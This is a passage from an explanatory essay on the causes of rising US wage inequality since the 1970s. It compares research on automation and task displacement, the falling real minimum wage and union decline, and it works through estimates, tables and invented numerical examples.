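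Computers may still have changed wages by replacing tasks. Autor, Levy and Murnane themselves found that much of the change in tasks took place inside occupations. If one secretary now organises conferences while another still types letters, their pay may diverge even though the survey records the same job for both. But the number of secretaries is then not evidence of what technology did to wages, and the job-polarisation literature had relied on such numbers.

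Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing*, first sorted individual workers, rather than occupations, into fixed bands of real hourly pay and followed the share of workers in each band from 1973. The middle shrank and the top band grew strongly, but the share in the bottom band fell slightly, so on this measure employment did not polarise. Because the bands are fixed, general pay growth can shrink the bottom band even while wages become more unequal. The result is still evidence against the claim that a class of badly paid workers is growing.

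Hunt and Nunn then repeated the usual comparison of occupations. They found that low-paid occupations gained employment share only between 2002 and 2012, and that the apparent earlier gain came from changes in the occupation codes. They concluded that this was too late for computers and automation to have caused both rising inequality and job polarisation. They published a revised version in 2022 as *Has U.S. Employment Really Polarized?* Their dates appear to conflict with the polarisation that Mishel and colleagues found in the 1980s, but part of the difference may come from how each defines polarisation. Mishel and colleagues count a decade as polarised if the bottom loses less employment share than the middle, whereas Hunt and Nunn look for a gain at the bottom.

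Hunt and Nunn add in a column that a worker's wage is only weakly linked to the average wage in their occupation. Some workers in low-paid occupations earn more than many in middle-paid ones, so a shift of employment towards low-paid occupations need not mean more low-paid workers.

### Counting the tasks that each group lost

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo avoided these problems in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022) by following groups of people instead of occupations. They divided American workers into about 500 groups by sex, education, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States, then estimated how many tasks each group had lost to machines in 49 industries.

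Nobody records lost tasks, so they inferred them from labour's share of value added, the part of an industry's income that goes to workers. Automation lowers that share, because machines now earn what people used to earn. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that within an industry the losses fell on workers in routine jobs. For each group they added up, across industries, the product of three numbers:

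task displacement = Σ (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (its concentration in routine jobs there, relative to the average worker) × (fall in the industry's labour share from automation)

Suppose automation lowers labour's share by 20 per cent in car manufacturing but not at all in hospitals, and two groups each earn half their pay in each industry. One group is twice as concentrated in the car industry's routine jobs as the average worker, so its displacement is 0.5 × 2 × 20, or 20 per cent. The other is half as concentrated as the average, so its displacement is 5 per cent. The model predicts that the first group's relative wage will fall, whatever happens to the number of jobs in any occupation.

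As predicted, groups that lost more tasks had slower wage growth between 1980 and 2016. Lost tasks accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the differences in wage growth across the 500 groups. Acemoglu told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the figure refers to inequality between groups. It does not mean that automation caused 50 to 70 per cent of the total rise in inequality, because much of that rise was among people in the same group.

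An industry's labour share can fall for reasons other than automation, such as employers gaining market power or workers losing their union. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also used only the part of each fall predicted by the industry's adoption of robots, specialised machinery and software. They then controlled for changes in market power and union membership, and the link between lost tasks and lower pay hardly changed. Their measure also includes offshoring, because it too takes tasks from American workers, but they found that it mattered less than automation.

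The minimum wage has no role in the basic model, which assumes competitive labour markets. Controls for sex and schooling can absorb some of its effect, since a lower minimum wage hurts women and people with little schooling most, but they do not measure it. The union result also needs care. Automation can weaken a union by removing its members' jobs, and employers may find it easier to automate where unions are weak. The controls make it unlikely that task displacement is only a disguised measure of union decline. They cannot cleanly divide the damage between two causes that feed each other. (Automation may also lower pay by removing jobs that carried rents.)

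Mishel's objections to automation accounts mostly predate this work, and he does not seem to have published a detailed reply to it. In *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, Mishel and Bivens (2017) responded to an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo on industrial robots and considered its estimated effects small. The Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* sets out Mishel's broader case, some of which also applies to the 2022 paper.

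One objection is that automation should show up in productivity and investment, but growth in both has slowed. American labour productivity grew by 3.3 per cent a year in 1995–2002, 2.2 per cent in 2002–07 and 1.3 per cent in 2007–16. Growth in capital fell from 5.1 to 2.9 then 1.7 per cent, and growth in software fell from about 16 to 4 per cent. Employment has also shifted between occupations more slowly since 2000 than in any earlier period since 1940, at half the rate of 1940–80.

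Acemoglu and Restrepo answer the objection about productivity by arguing that much recent technology, such as self-checkout machines, is "so-so automation", which is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces. Output then hardly grows, but the displaced workers still lose their tasks. In the invented economy above, output rose by 5 per cent while middle pay fell by 21 per cent. Their argument explains the fall in investment less well, since firms have to buy even mediocre machines. Their main estimate also compares 1980 with 2016, so it cannot show whether the damage slowed after 2000, when the 90/50 gap was still growing.

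Mishel also stresses that group averages leave out much of the rise in inequality. By his figures, about 60 per cent of the rise took place among workers with the same education, and the top 1 per cent of earners pulled away from everyone else. Acemoglu and Restrepo's groups are finer than education groups, so they capture part of that 60 per cent. But their measure is the same for two men of the same age, education and background, even if one now earns twice as much as the other, and it was not designed to explain the pay of chief executives.

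The 2022 measure also counts the tasks that workers lost but not the new ones they gained. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work*, find that new kinds of work create new forms of expertise that employers pay extra for. If that work went mainly to groups that lost few tasks, the 2022 estimate of automation's effect may include some of the effect of new work.

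### When automation raises an occupation's pay

It is still strange that routine occupations lost jobs without consistently losing pay. Autor and Thompson (2025) suggest in *Expertise* that the effect on pay depends on which tasks remain. Computers took over a great deal of work from both accounting clerks and stock clerks. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problems that need training, whereas stock clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as checking prices and compiling inventories, and kept counting and shelving.

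Autor and Thompson assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. When the simple tasks are automated, fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls relative to other occupations. Automating the expert tasks has the opposite effects. The two occupations did move in opposite directions between 1980 and 2018.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
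|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea on 303 occupations, they measured expertise from the words in official task descriptions rather than from wages. A word counts as expert if it is rare in everyday English and tends to appear in a predictable field, such as plumbing or engineering. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using software that identifies sentences with similar meanings, to find which tasks had disappeared, survived or arrived. Relative pay rose and employment shrank in occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones. The reverse happened in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones.

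The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew in both pay and employment, consistent with rising demand for their work. Occupations that lost tasks shrank, though their pay did not fall. Because expertise moved pay and employment in opposite directions and the number of tasks moved them in the same direction, the overall link between job growth and pay growth could be close to zero, as Mishel and colleagues found. Their finding is therefore much weaker evidence against the influence of technology than it once seemed.

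Autor and Thompson acknowledge that clerks' employment may fall because more productive clerks satisfy the demand for their work, rather than because too few people qualify. The higher average wage is also little evidence of how the clerks who left fared. Some of them were presumably the least qualified, and their departure would raise the average even if nobody who stayed got a raise.

The routine-task account addresses pay differences between occupations, but most of the growth in inequality was within them. No version of the account fits the bottom of the distribution in the 1980s either. The median American woman earned 1.47 times as much as a woman at the 10th percentile in 1979 and 1.91 times as much in 1988, because pay at the 10th percentile fell by 17 per cent while the median rose by 8 per cent. Computers that replaced typists should have hurt women in the middle more than the cleaners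 and waitresses below them. Displaced typists did not crowd into service jobs and push down pay there, since the share of working women in those jobs fell slightly over the decade.

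## How much did the minimum wage matter?

The federal minimum wage lost 27 per cent of its real value between 1979 and 1988, when the worst-paid women fell much further behind. Congress left it at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose. Most economists accept that this increased inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution, the part that technological accounts explain worst, but they disagree about how much. Estimates for men and women together range from about a third to all of the 1980s rise in the 50/10 gap.

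Suppose the median woman earns $10 an hour, and the woman at the 10th percentile would earn $5 without a minimum wage. With a minimum wage of $6, she earns $6, and the 50/10 gap is 51 log points. If inflation then cuts the real minimum wage to $4.40, her pay falls to $5 and the gap widens to 69 log points, although no employer has changed its technology.

The minimum wage directly affects the 10th percentile of wages only if it is at least that high. In 1979, the minimum in the typical state stood at the 12th percentile of women's wages. Among men, employers paid the minimum or less for fewer than 6 per cent of hours in every year from 1979 to 2012. A man at the 10th percentile therefore earned more than the minimum, which could affect his pay mainly through spillovers, its effects on workers it does not directly cover. For example, a shop that has to raise its newest cashier from $8 to $9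 may also raise the supervisor from $9 to $10 to keep a difference between them. Most of the disagreement is about how far up the wage distribution such raises go.

### Rebuilding the wages of 1988

In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) estimated what American wages would have looked like in 1988 if the minimum wage had kept its 1979 real value. They replaced the part of the 1988 distribution at or below that minimum with the corresponding part of the 1979 distribution, reweighted to match the 1988 workforce. The table shows their results in log points.

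| Wage gap, 1979–88 | Men: total rise | Men: due to the minimum wage | Women: total rise | Women: due to the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/10 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 24.3 | 15.0 |
| 90/50 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| 90/10 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 32.8 | 14.8 |

DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux attribute 66 per cent of the rise in men's 50/10 gap and 62 per cent of the rise in women's to the minimum wage. The figure for men is surprising because they assumed that the minimum wage had no spillovers to wages above it. They still found a large effect because many more men earned less than the real 1979 minimum by 1988, so restoring it would have raised more men's wages than it had in 1979. But more men fell below that level partly because demand for less skilled men had weakened. When DiNardo and colleagues accounted for supply and demand before the minimum wage, the effect of the minimum wage was smaller.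 Depending on the order, it explains about 40 to 65 per cent of the rise in the 50/10 gap.

The result also depends on the cut-off used for the 1979 minimum wage. The minimum was $2.90, but DiNardo and colleagues used $3.00 because so many workers reported earning exactly that. With $2.90, the share falls to 44 per cent for men and 49 per cent for women.

Evidence from the 1970s supports their account. The real minimum wage rose between 1973 and 1979, and by the same method this rise explains 35 per cent of the fall in the standard deviation of men's log wages in that period and 29 per cent of the fall in women's. But the method is closer to a simulation than a test, because it assumes that the 1979 minimum wage would have affected wages in 1988 as it had in 1979.

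### Comparing states

National data cannot show how much the minimum wage affected inequality in the 1980s, because the minimum wage fell steadily while inequality rose steadily. *Wage Inequality in the United States During the 1980s* (Lee 1999) instead compares states, since a single federal minimum matters more where wages are low. In 1979 the federal minimum was at the 28th percentile of women's wages in Mississippi, but at the 12th in the typical state.

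In the three lowest-wage states in Lee's comparison (South Dakota, Mississippi and Arkansas), the 50/10 gap widened by about 20 log points in the 1980s. It then narrowed by about 5 log points between 1989 and 1991, when Congress raised the minimum to $4.25. In the three highest-wage states (New Jersey, Michigan and Maryland), the gap hardly changed in either period.

Lee's regressions related each part of a state's wage distribution to its "effective" minimum, the distance between the minimum wage and the state's median. In logs, with m for the minimum wage and w(p) for the wage at percentile p,

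w(p) − w(50) = β₁ · (m − w(50)) + β₂ · (m − w(50))² + year effect

The squared term allows a change in the minimum wage to have a larger effect where the minimum is already close to the median. The estimates imply that the falling minimum wage caused almost all the growth in the 50/10 gap and up to 80 per cent of the growth in residual inequality.

This holds only if low-wage and high-wage states would have had equally unequal wages without a minimum. Lee tested this assumption on the upper half of the wage distribution, which the minimum should not affect. He found no evidence against it for women or for all workers together, but the test raised doubts about the estimates for men.

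Autor, Manning and Smith (2016), in *The contribution of the minimum wage to US wage inequality*, found two errors in this method. The first arises because the median appears on both sides of the equation. If the survey overstates a state's median by 2 per cent one year, the 10th percentile and the minimum wage both look 2 points further below the median than they are. In the regression, this looks like a weaker minimum producing a wider gap, although neither the minimum nor the gap has changed.

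The second source of error is that high-wage states are more unequal for other reasons. Autor, Manning and Smith showed this with the gap between the 60th and 40th percentiles, which are both too far above the minimum wage to be affected by it. Since the minimum is also least binding in high-wage states, Lee's regression attributes to it differences that have other causes. Both errors exaggerate the minimum's effect in the lower half of the distribution. In the upper half they bias the estimate in opposite directions, which explains how Lee's check could show no problem for women even though the estimate for the lower half was too high.

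They corrected the first error by using only the variation in the effective minimum that came from changes in the law. They corrected the second by allowing each state its own level and trend of inequality. Both corrections required states with their own minimum wages. Only one state besides Alaska had a minimum higher than the federal one by 1985, but 31 did by 2008, so they used data up to 2012.

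With these corrections, a 10-point rise in the effective minimum narrows the 50/10 gap by about 2 log points among women and by no more than 0.5 among men. Women's 50/10 gap widened by nearly 25 log points between 1979 and 1989, and would have widened by 11 to 15 without the fall in the minimum wage. The fall in the minimum wage therefore explains 40 to 55 per cent of the widening among women. It explains 30 to 40 per cent among all workers and very little among men.

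### Are spillovers real?

Even these smaller estimates depend on spillovers, because in most years the minimum wage was below the 10th percentile. Autor, Manning and Smith suspected that some of the apparent spillovers came from errors in the survey data. Suppose exactly 5 per cent of workers earn the minimum, but misreporting spreads them across the 1st to 9th percentiles of reported pay. A rise in the minimum would then seem to raise pay at the 9th percentile, even if nobody above the minimum got a raise.

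David Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith tested whether the minimum wage's apparent spillovers to workers paid above it were real or came from misreported wages. If only workers on the minimum benefit from an increase, and 5 per cent of workers are on it, a 10 per cent increase raises the average log wage by about 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. A larger response would show that spillovers are real. Outside jobs with tips, most reports of pay below the legal minimum must be mistakes. They used these reports to infer that about 80 per cent of workers report their wage correctly, and to estimate the true share of workers on the minimum. The response of average wages matched that share in almost every year, so they could not rule out that all the spillovers came from misreporting. They called for payroll data to settle the question, since their test assumes, for example, that people overstate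 and understate their pay equally often.

Other evidence suggests that at least some spillovers are real. One large retailer had a policy of raising the pay of workers who earned up to 15 per cent more than a new minimum. Cengiz, Dube and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, studied 138 increases in state minimum wages and found that pay rose for workers earning up to $3 an hour above the new minimum. These raises made up about 40 per cent of the total gain in wages and went to people who already had jobs, not to new entrants. That pattern is consistent with employers wanting to preserve pay differences among their staff, and misreporting alone would not obviously produce it.

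Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, re-examined the 1980s with a method that avoids the problem with the median in Lee's approach. They set 57 wage levels and estimated the probability that a worker earns more than each one, given the worker's traits, state and year, and whether the level lies above or below the minimum wage. Because this method does not depend on state laws, they could also use changes in the federal minimum. The spillovers they estimate are about as large as Lee's in the 1980s but smaller in later years. With spillovers included, the minimum wage explains two-thirds of the rise in inequality in the lower half of the women's wage distribution.

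The results of Autor, Manning and Smith and of Fortin and colleagues may therefore both be right for the periods that supply most of their evidence. Autor, Manning and Smith estimated the effect of the minimum wage mostly from state increases after the 1980s. They then applied that estimate to the fall in the real federal minimum during the 1980s, which was much larger than those increases and lasted a decade. Fortin and colleagues suggest that a large and lasting change can alter which firms exist. If employers have monopsony power, a high minimum closes some unproductive firms and their workers move to better-paying ones, while a low minimum lets such firms survive. A small increase that inflation soon erodes is unlikely to close such firms.

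Most of this evidence is consistent with the minimum wage explaining about half to two-thirds of the rise among women. The case for a large effect on men is much weaker, and the rise among men was smaller.

### Job losses

If a higher minimum wage destroys low-paid jobs, the lowest wages disappear from the data. Measured inequality then falls even if nobody gets a raise, and the result looks like a spillover. The same problem applies in reverse to the 1980s, when a falling minimum may have created low-paid jobs. The studies of wage distributions mostly assume that the minimum wage did not affect employment.

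Allowing for job losses changes the estimates little. DiNardo and colleagues repeated their calculation assuming that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduces employment by 1.5 per cent. The share of the rise in the 50/10 gap that they attributed to the minimum wage went from 66 to 71 per cent for men and from 62 to 61 per cent for women. Autor, Manning and Smith dropped workers under 25, who are most likely to lose their jobs, and reached similar conclusions.

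Cengiz and colleagues compared the number of jobs that disappeared below a new minimum wage with the number that appeared at or just above it. Over the five years after an increase, the two numbers nearly matched. Employment among affected workers rose by 2.8 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and their average pay rose by 6.8 per cent. The study found some signs of job losses in manufacturing and other industries exposed to trade. It covered minimum wages only up to about 59 per cent of the median wage, so the result may not extend to much higher minimum wages.

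### A minimum wage inside the canonical model

The evidence so far concerns the 50/10 gap, but the skill-biased account is mainly about the college premium. DiNardo and colleagues found that the minimum wage explained only a tenth of the rise in the premium among men in their first ten years of work, and none of it among men with 20 to 29 years of experience. Vogel (2025) argues in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage* that such calculations miss most of the effect because it takes years to develop.

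Vogel adds monopsony power, unemployment and a minimum wage to the canonical model. A worker who leaves unemployment starts at the minimum wage. Each time another employer makes an offer, the worker's pay rises part of the way to the value of what he or she produces. The starting wage therefore affects every later wage, though by less each time.

The table applies Vogel's illustrative settings to a less educated worker who produces $20 an hour. Each offer closes a quarter of the remaining gap.

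| Job | Hourly pay, minimum of $9 | Hourly pay, minimum of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| First job after unemployment | $9.00 | $10.00 |
| After one move | $11.75 | $12.50 |
| After two moves | $13.81 | $14.38 |
| After three moves | $15.36 | $15.78 |

When the minimum wage rises to $10, only workers earning $9 get an immediate raise. With Vogel's rates of job loss and job offers, that is about 18 per cent of workers, so average pay rises by about 18 cents. Over the following years, workers who started at $10 move up and replace those who started at $9, and the gain in average pay reaches about 46 cents. If graduates produce $40 an hour and face the same rules, they gain the same number of cents, which is a smaller fraction of their pay. The college premium therefore falls by about 0.5 log points at first and 1.3 in the long run.

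A fall in the minimum wage can lower the average pay of less educated workers even while they become more productive. The model can therefore account for the fall in their real wages in the 1980s, which technological progress cannot cause in the standard version.

In a 2023 working paper of the same title, Vogel tested the idea on the 50 states by comparing changes in each state's college premium with changes in its minimum wage, scaled by the gap between the shares of non-graduates' and graduates' pay that came from minimum-wage jobs. A coefficient of 1 means that the minimum wage affects only workers who earn it. The estimates were 1.1 to 1.3 after one year and 2.7 to 3.0 after nine, so spillovers to higher-paid workers account for about 65 per cent of the long-run effect. Pay at the 20th percentile also responded nearly three times as strongly over nine years as over one. The published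 article reports that the effect on real wages grows substantially within three years.

This slow growth helps explain the disagreement about spillovers. Vogel's state estimates imply almost no spillovers over a single year, as Autor, Manning and Smith found with annual changes. Averaged over five years, the estimates imply that spillovers make up about 40 per cent of the effect, as Cengiz and colleagues found. But Vogel did not follow individual workers, so there is no direct evidence that people moving between jobs cause the delay.

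Vogel added the real minimum wage to Katz and Murphy's national regression. He estimated that the fall in the real minimum wage between 1979 and 1989 raised the college premium by 3.7 to 5.3 per cent, about a third of the total rise. Slower growth in the supply of graduates accounted for about half. Adding the minimum wage also made the equation more stable.

| Years | Minimum wage included? | Demand trend (log points a year) | Supply coefficient |
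|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–87 | No | 2.4 | −0.60 |
| 1963–2017 | No | 1.8 | −0.44 |
| 1963–2017 | Yes | 2.1 | −0.56 |
| 1963–87 | Yes | 2.2 | −0.59 |

When the model leaves out the minimum wage, adding the later years cuts the estimated growth of demand for graduates by a quarter. Including the minimum wage removes most of that slowdown. The real minimum wage stopped falling around 1990 and many states later raised their own, which held down the graduate wage premium. A model that leaves out the minimum wage can only attribute this effect to technology.

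Autor, Katz and Kearney had run nearly the same regression in 2008 and concluded that the minimum wage had little effect. Their conclusion depended on using a cubic demand trend. Vogel reran the regression on their data with polynomial trends of every degree from one to six, and the minimum wage mattered in all but the cubic version.

Francis's warnings about short national series apply here too. But the minimum wage is set by law and measured independently of the college premium, so including it is easier to defend than adding a break after seeing the data. Vogel's national regressions also help explain Francis's finding that annual changes in supply hardly affect the premium. The supply coefficient is only −0.06 for one-year changes, but its magnitude grows steadily with the length of the change, reaching −0.49 over six years. This is as expected if employers adjust pay slowly, although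 six-year changes overlap and contain few independent observations.

Vogel's estimate of a third is larger than DiNardo and colleagues' partly because Vogel compares college graduates with everyone else, including high-school dropouts, who are the most likely to earn the minimum. In the 2023 working paper, Vogel gave the minimum wage a "central role" in shaping the college premium, but in the published 2025 article only "a role".

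### The upper half

No study attributes the growing gap between the middle and the top to the minimum wage. DiNardo and colleagues found that the minimum wage explained none of the rise in the 90/50 gap in the 1980s, for men or women. Lee, who gave it the largest role in the lower half, still found that changes above the median substantially increased inequality among men and among women. In Vogel's state estimates, the effects at the 75th and 90th percentiles are close to zero even after nine years.

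The falling minimum wage is a weaker explanation of rising wage inequality among men than among women. Most of the long rise in men's inequality was above the median, and it continued after the minimum wage had stopped falling. Among women in the 1980s, the gap below the median (50/10) grew almost three times as much as the gap above it (90/50).

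## How much did unions and bargaining power matter?

Unions are more likely than the minimum wage to have affected the upper half of men's wages, because many union members were men in middle-paid jobs. If those men lose the extra pay a union won them, the 90/50 gap widens even if nobody at the top earns more. Unions shrank as inequality rose. Between 1973 and 2007, the share of private-sector workers in a union fell from 34 to 8 per cent among men and from 16 to 6 per cent among women, according to Western and Rosenfeld's *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2011). Most estimates attribute between a tenth and a third of the rise in men's wage inequality to this decline, and a smaller share of the rise among women.

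### How unions change pay

Unions affect wages most directly through the union premium, the gap in pay between members and similar non-members. American estimates usually put it at 10 to 20 log points, and it is larger for less educated workers. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, find that the premium in family income shrinks by about 4 log points with each extra year of schooling. A family with a high-school diploma therefore gains about 16 log points more from membership than one with a four-year degree.

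Unions also narrow pay gaps among their own members. A collective agreement usually sets a standard rate for each job, so managers have less room to pay some people more than others. In 1973–84 the variance of log hourly wages was 0.12 among union men and 0.29 among non-union men. The difference is partly due to union members doing similar jobs, but Farber and colleagues find much the same pattern among families with the same education, age and other traits.

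Unions can also affect the pay of non-members. Suppose a unionised warehouse pays $22 an hour and a non-union one nearby pays $18. The non-union warehouse may raise its pay to $20 to give its workers less reason to unionise, which economists call the threat effect. But the unionised warehouse may also hire fewer people at $22, and the workers it turns away may compete for non-union jobs and push down pay there. Most studies find that non-union pay is higher in industries where unions are strong, which favours the threat effect, although these industries may also employ more skilled workers or earn higher profits, which could also explain the higher pay.

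Western and Rosenfeld add a fourth channel, the "moral economy", in which unions spread norms of fair pay that employers follow even without a threat of unionisation. In 1948 General Motors agreed to raise its workers' pay by 2 per cent a year plus the rise in the cost of living, and wages across manufacturing broadly followed this formula until 1980. A survey of large non-union companies in the 1970s found that they watched union contracts closely even in industries where organisers were unlikely to appear, which is hard to explain by the threat of unionisation alone.

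### Estimates since the 1970s

Early studies counted only the effect of unions on their members' pay, and attributed 10 to 20 per cent of the growth in men's wage inequality between the late 1970s and the late 1980s to union decline. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux found that the effect was mainly in the upper half of the wage distribution, where union decline explained nearly a third of the growth in the 90/50 gap.

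Western and Rosenfeld wanted to include non-members in their analysis. They used the Current Population Survey's questions on current pay for private-sector employees who worked at least 30 hours a week, and corrected for the roughly 2.5 per cent of people who misreport whether they belong to a union. When few workers are members, most of these mistakes come from non-members, which inflates the reported membership rate. A reported rate of 10 per cent corresponds to a true rate of 7.9 per cent.

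For each year they fitted two equations. One predicts a worker's average log wage, and the other predicts how widely the wages of similar workers vary around that average:

average log wage = α₁·x + α₂·u + α₃·U

log of the variance = β₁·x + β₂·u + β₃·U

Here x stands for schooling, age, race and region, and u shows whether the worker belongs to a union. U is the share of workers in the same industry and region who are union members, which Western and Rosenfeld measured for 18 industries in each of four regions. If β₃ is negative, pay is more equal where unions are stronger, even among non-members.

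They then recalculated the rise in inequality in steps. They first reweighted the data to restore the 1973 membership rate, as Lemieux had done with age and schooling. Next they also held U and its two coefficients at their 1973 values, and finally they did the same with the coefficients on schooling.

| Held at 1973 values | Men: growth in variance of log wages | Men: share explained | Women: growth in variance of log wages | Women: share explained |
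|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.102 | – | 0.098 | – |
| Union membership | 0.081 | 20% | 0.097 | 2% |
| Membership and U | 0.067 | 34% | 0.078 | 20% |
| Membership, U and pay gaps by schooling | 0.025 | 75% | 0.035 | 64% |

The second step is the doubtful one. With U held at its 1973 value, inequality among men with the same traits would not have risen in 34 years, which seems too large an effect for unions alone. U was high in industries such as transport, utilities and car making, which also went through deregulation, automation or import competition. Western and Rosenfeld could not control for industry, because differences between industries and regions account for nearly all the variation in U. Holding α₃ and β₃ at their 1973 values also attributes to unions any change in how pay differed between strongly and weakly unionised industries, whatever caused it. Western and Rosenfeld accept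 that their figures describe an association and do not show what would have happened if unions had survived.

Fortin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about non-members with the method they used for the minimum wage. They found that threat effects double the contribution of union decline to the rise in men's wage inequality between 1979 and 2017. Counting only members' pay therefore probably misses much of the effect of union decline, but no study observes the threat directly, and each infers it from the pay of non-members in places where unions are strong.

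### Unions since 1936

The Current Population Survey did not ask about union membership until 1973, when unions were already shrinking, but opinion pollsters had asked much earlier. Farber and colleagues combined more than 500 surveys, mostly by Gallup, with about 980,000 respondents between 1936 and 1986, and used the Current Population Survey for later years. Gallup asked whether the respondent or a spouse belonged to a union, so the results concern family income, not individual wages. Gallup's early interviewers also spoke to too few Southerners and too many well-off people, so Farber and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for this.

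The union family premium stayed between 10 and 20 log points for almost the whole period, but the kind of family that belonged to a union changed. Around 1960, each extra year of schooling lowered the chance of living in a union household by about 5 percentage points, but by about 2000 this link had disappeared. In the 1960s, non-white families were also more likely than white families to be union households. Unions therefore reduced inequality most in the middle of the century, when they had the most members and those members would otherwise have earned the least.

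Farber and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in three ways. They first calculated what the income distribution would look like if union families earned what similar non-union families earned. They then added union membership to a regression like Katz and Murphy's, using national data from 1940 to 2014. Finally, they compared states, controlling for lasting differences in inequality between states and for national changes from year to year. The table shows the results for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it.

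| Method | Share of the fall in inequality, 1936–68 | Share of the rise, 1968–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of union families only | 24% | 10% |
| National data over time | 35% | 21% |
| Comparison of states | 14–17% | 12–15% |

The national estimates are the least reliable, because union membership and inequality both drifted for decades, so Francis's warning about spurious regression applies here too. Farber and colleagues treat the national estimates as an upper bound. Comparing states is more credible, because it removes the effect of any technology that reached all states at once.

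The national and between-state estimates differ most on the college premium. In the national data, a 10-point fall in union membership is associated with a rise of about 11 log points in the premium. The between-state estimate is only about 2 log points and is hard to distinguish from zero. The relative supply of graduates still has a coefficient of −0.59 in the national regression, close to earlier estimates, so unions and schooling could both have moved the premium.

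The calculation from union families' pay attributes 80 per cent of the rise in the college premium after 1968 to unions. But the premium in family income rose by only 6.9 log points in those data, of which unions account for 5.5. The premium in individual wages rose by about 27 log points between 1979 and 2017, and 5.5 points would be about a fifth of that.

Researchers also agree less about which half of the wage distribution unions compressed. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux found the effect mainly above the median. In national data, Farber and colleagues found that union membership is clearly linked to men's 50/10 gap but not to their 90/50 gap. The studies use different years and methods, and the claim that union decline explains the long rise in inequality above the median rests mostly on DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux.

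### Who gets a union job?

The union wage premium might partly reflect who holds union jobs. A union job at $25 an hour attracts many applicants who could earn only $18 elsewhere, so the employer can choose the most able. An engineer who could earn $50 elsewhere has little reason to apply for a union job that pays less, and the engineers who do apply may be less able than their degrees suggest. Comparisons of members with non-members would then overstate the premium for less educated workers and understate it for highly educated ones.

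Comparing union members with similar non-members can overstate the union pay premium for low-skilled workers and understate it for high-skilled workers, because members and non-members may differ in ability that the data don't record. David Card tested this in 1996 by following workers who moved between union and non-union jobs. He concluded that the two errors roughly cancel, so the estimated average premium is about right. But both errors make unions look more equalising than they are, so these comparisons probably overstate how much unions reduce inequality through their members' pay.

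Other evidence on the average union wage premium is mixed. Studies of workers who lost their jobs, and so did not choose when to move, find a premium of about 15 per cent. Studies that compare workplaces where a union narrowly won a vote with those where it narrowly lost find little effect on wages. Farber and colleagues reply that a close vote suggests workers expected little from the union, and that most unionised workplaces had organised long before the votes in these studies. This is a reasonable defence of the premium for the unions of 1970, but it also suggests that new unions in recent decades have raised wages less.

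### Did technology weaken the unions?

Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Giovanni Violante argue in *Deunionization, Technical Change and Inequality* (2001) that union decline may itself be a result of technology. In their account, skilled workers accept a union that narrows pay gaps only while it brings them something in return. If new technology raises what they can earn elsewhere, they leave and the union collapses.

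In an invented example, a skilled worker can earn $28 an hour at a non-union firm and an unskilled worker $16. At a unionised firm, the union wins an extra $6 for each pair of one skilled and one unskilled worker, so the pair receives $50. The union sets skilled pay at 1.5 times unskilled pay, which gives $30 and $20, and both workers earn more than they would at a non-union firm. Technology then raises the skilled worker's non-union wage to $38. The unionised pair would now receive $60, divided into $36 and $24. Skilled workers can earn more at non-union firms, so they quit or vote the union out, and pay at the firm becomes $38 and $16.

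The pay gap widens by 31 log points at the non-union firm and by 46 at the firm that lost its union. The unskilled worker's pay also falls by a fifth.

The 46 points cannot be divided neatly between the two causes, because removing either one would have prevented the whole rise. If technology had not changed, the union would have survived and the gap at that firm would not have widened. If every firm had kept the union's pay rule, skilled workers would have had no better-paid jobs to move to, and the gap would not have widened either.

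Two of Farber and colleagues' findings count against the view that technology drove union membership down. Models of this kind predict that the union premium should also shrink, but it has hardly changed. And if skilled workers left unions first, members should have become less educated relative to other workers, but since the 1960s they have become relatively more educated. The growth of public-sector unions is part of the reason, but the trend is the same among families with no public-sector worker. The education finding is not decisive, because the unions that survive may be those whose members have similar skills.

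Changes in the law provide a more direct test. Most of the growth in American unions came in two short bursts, after the Wagner Act of 1935 legalised union organising and during the Second World War, when the government let unions enrol workers by default at firms with defence contracts. Farber and colleagues measured how many members each state gained through the Wagner Act's procedures and how much defence spending it received. States more exposed to these policies gained more union members and became more equal in those years, but followed a similar path to other states afterwards.

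During the Korean War, defence contracts went to largely the same states as in the Second World War, but the government did not attach pro-union conditions to them, and the spending had no visible effect on union membership or inequality. This makes it unlikely that war production alone narrowed income gaps in the 1940s.

Farber and colleagues estimate that a 10-point rise in union membership lowers the share of income going to the top tenth by 6.2 percentage points, about fifteen times the effect found in an ordinary comparison of states. They suggest that unions had unusual power during the New Deal and the war because they organised the biggest firms, such as General Motors and U.S. Steel. The New Deal and the war may also have reduced inequality in ways that the study did not measure.

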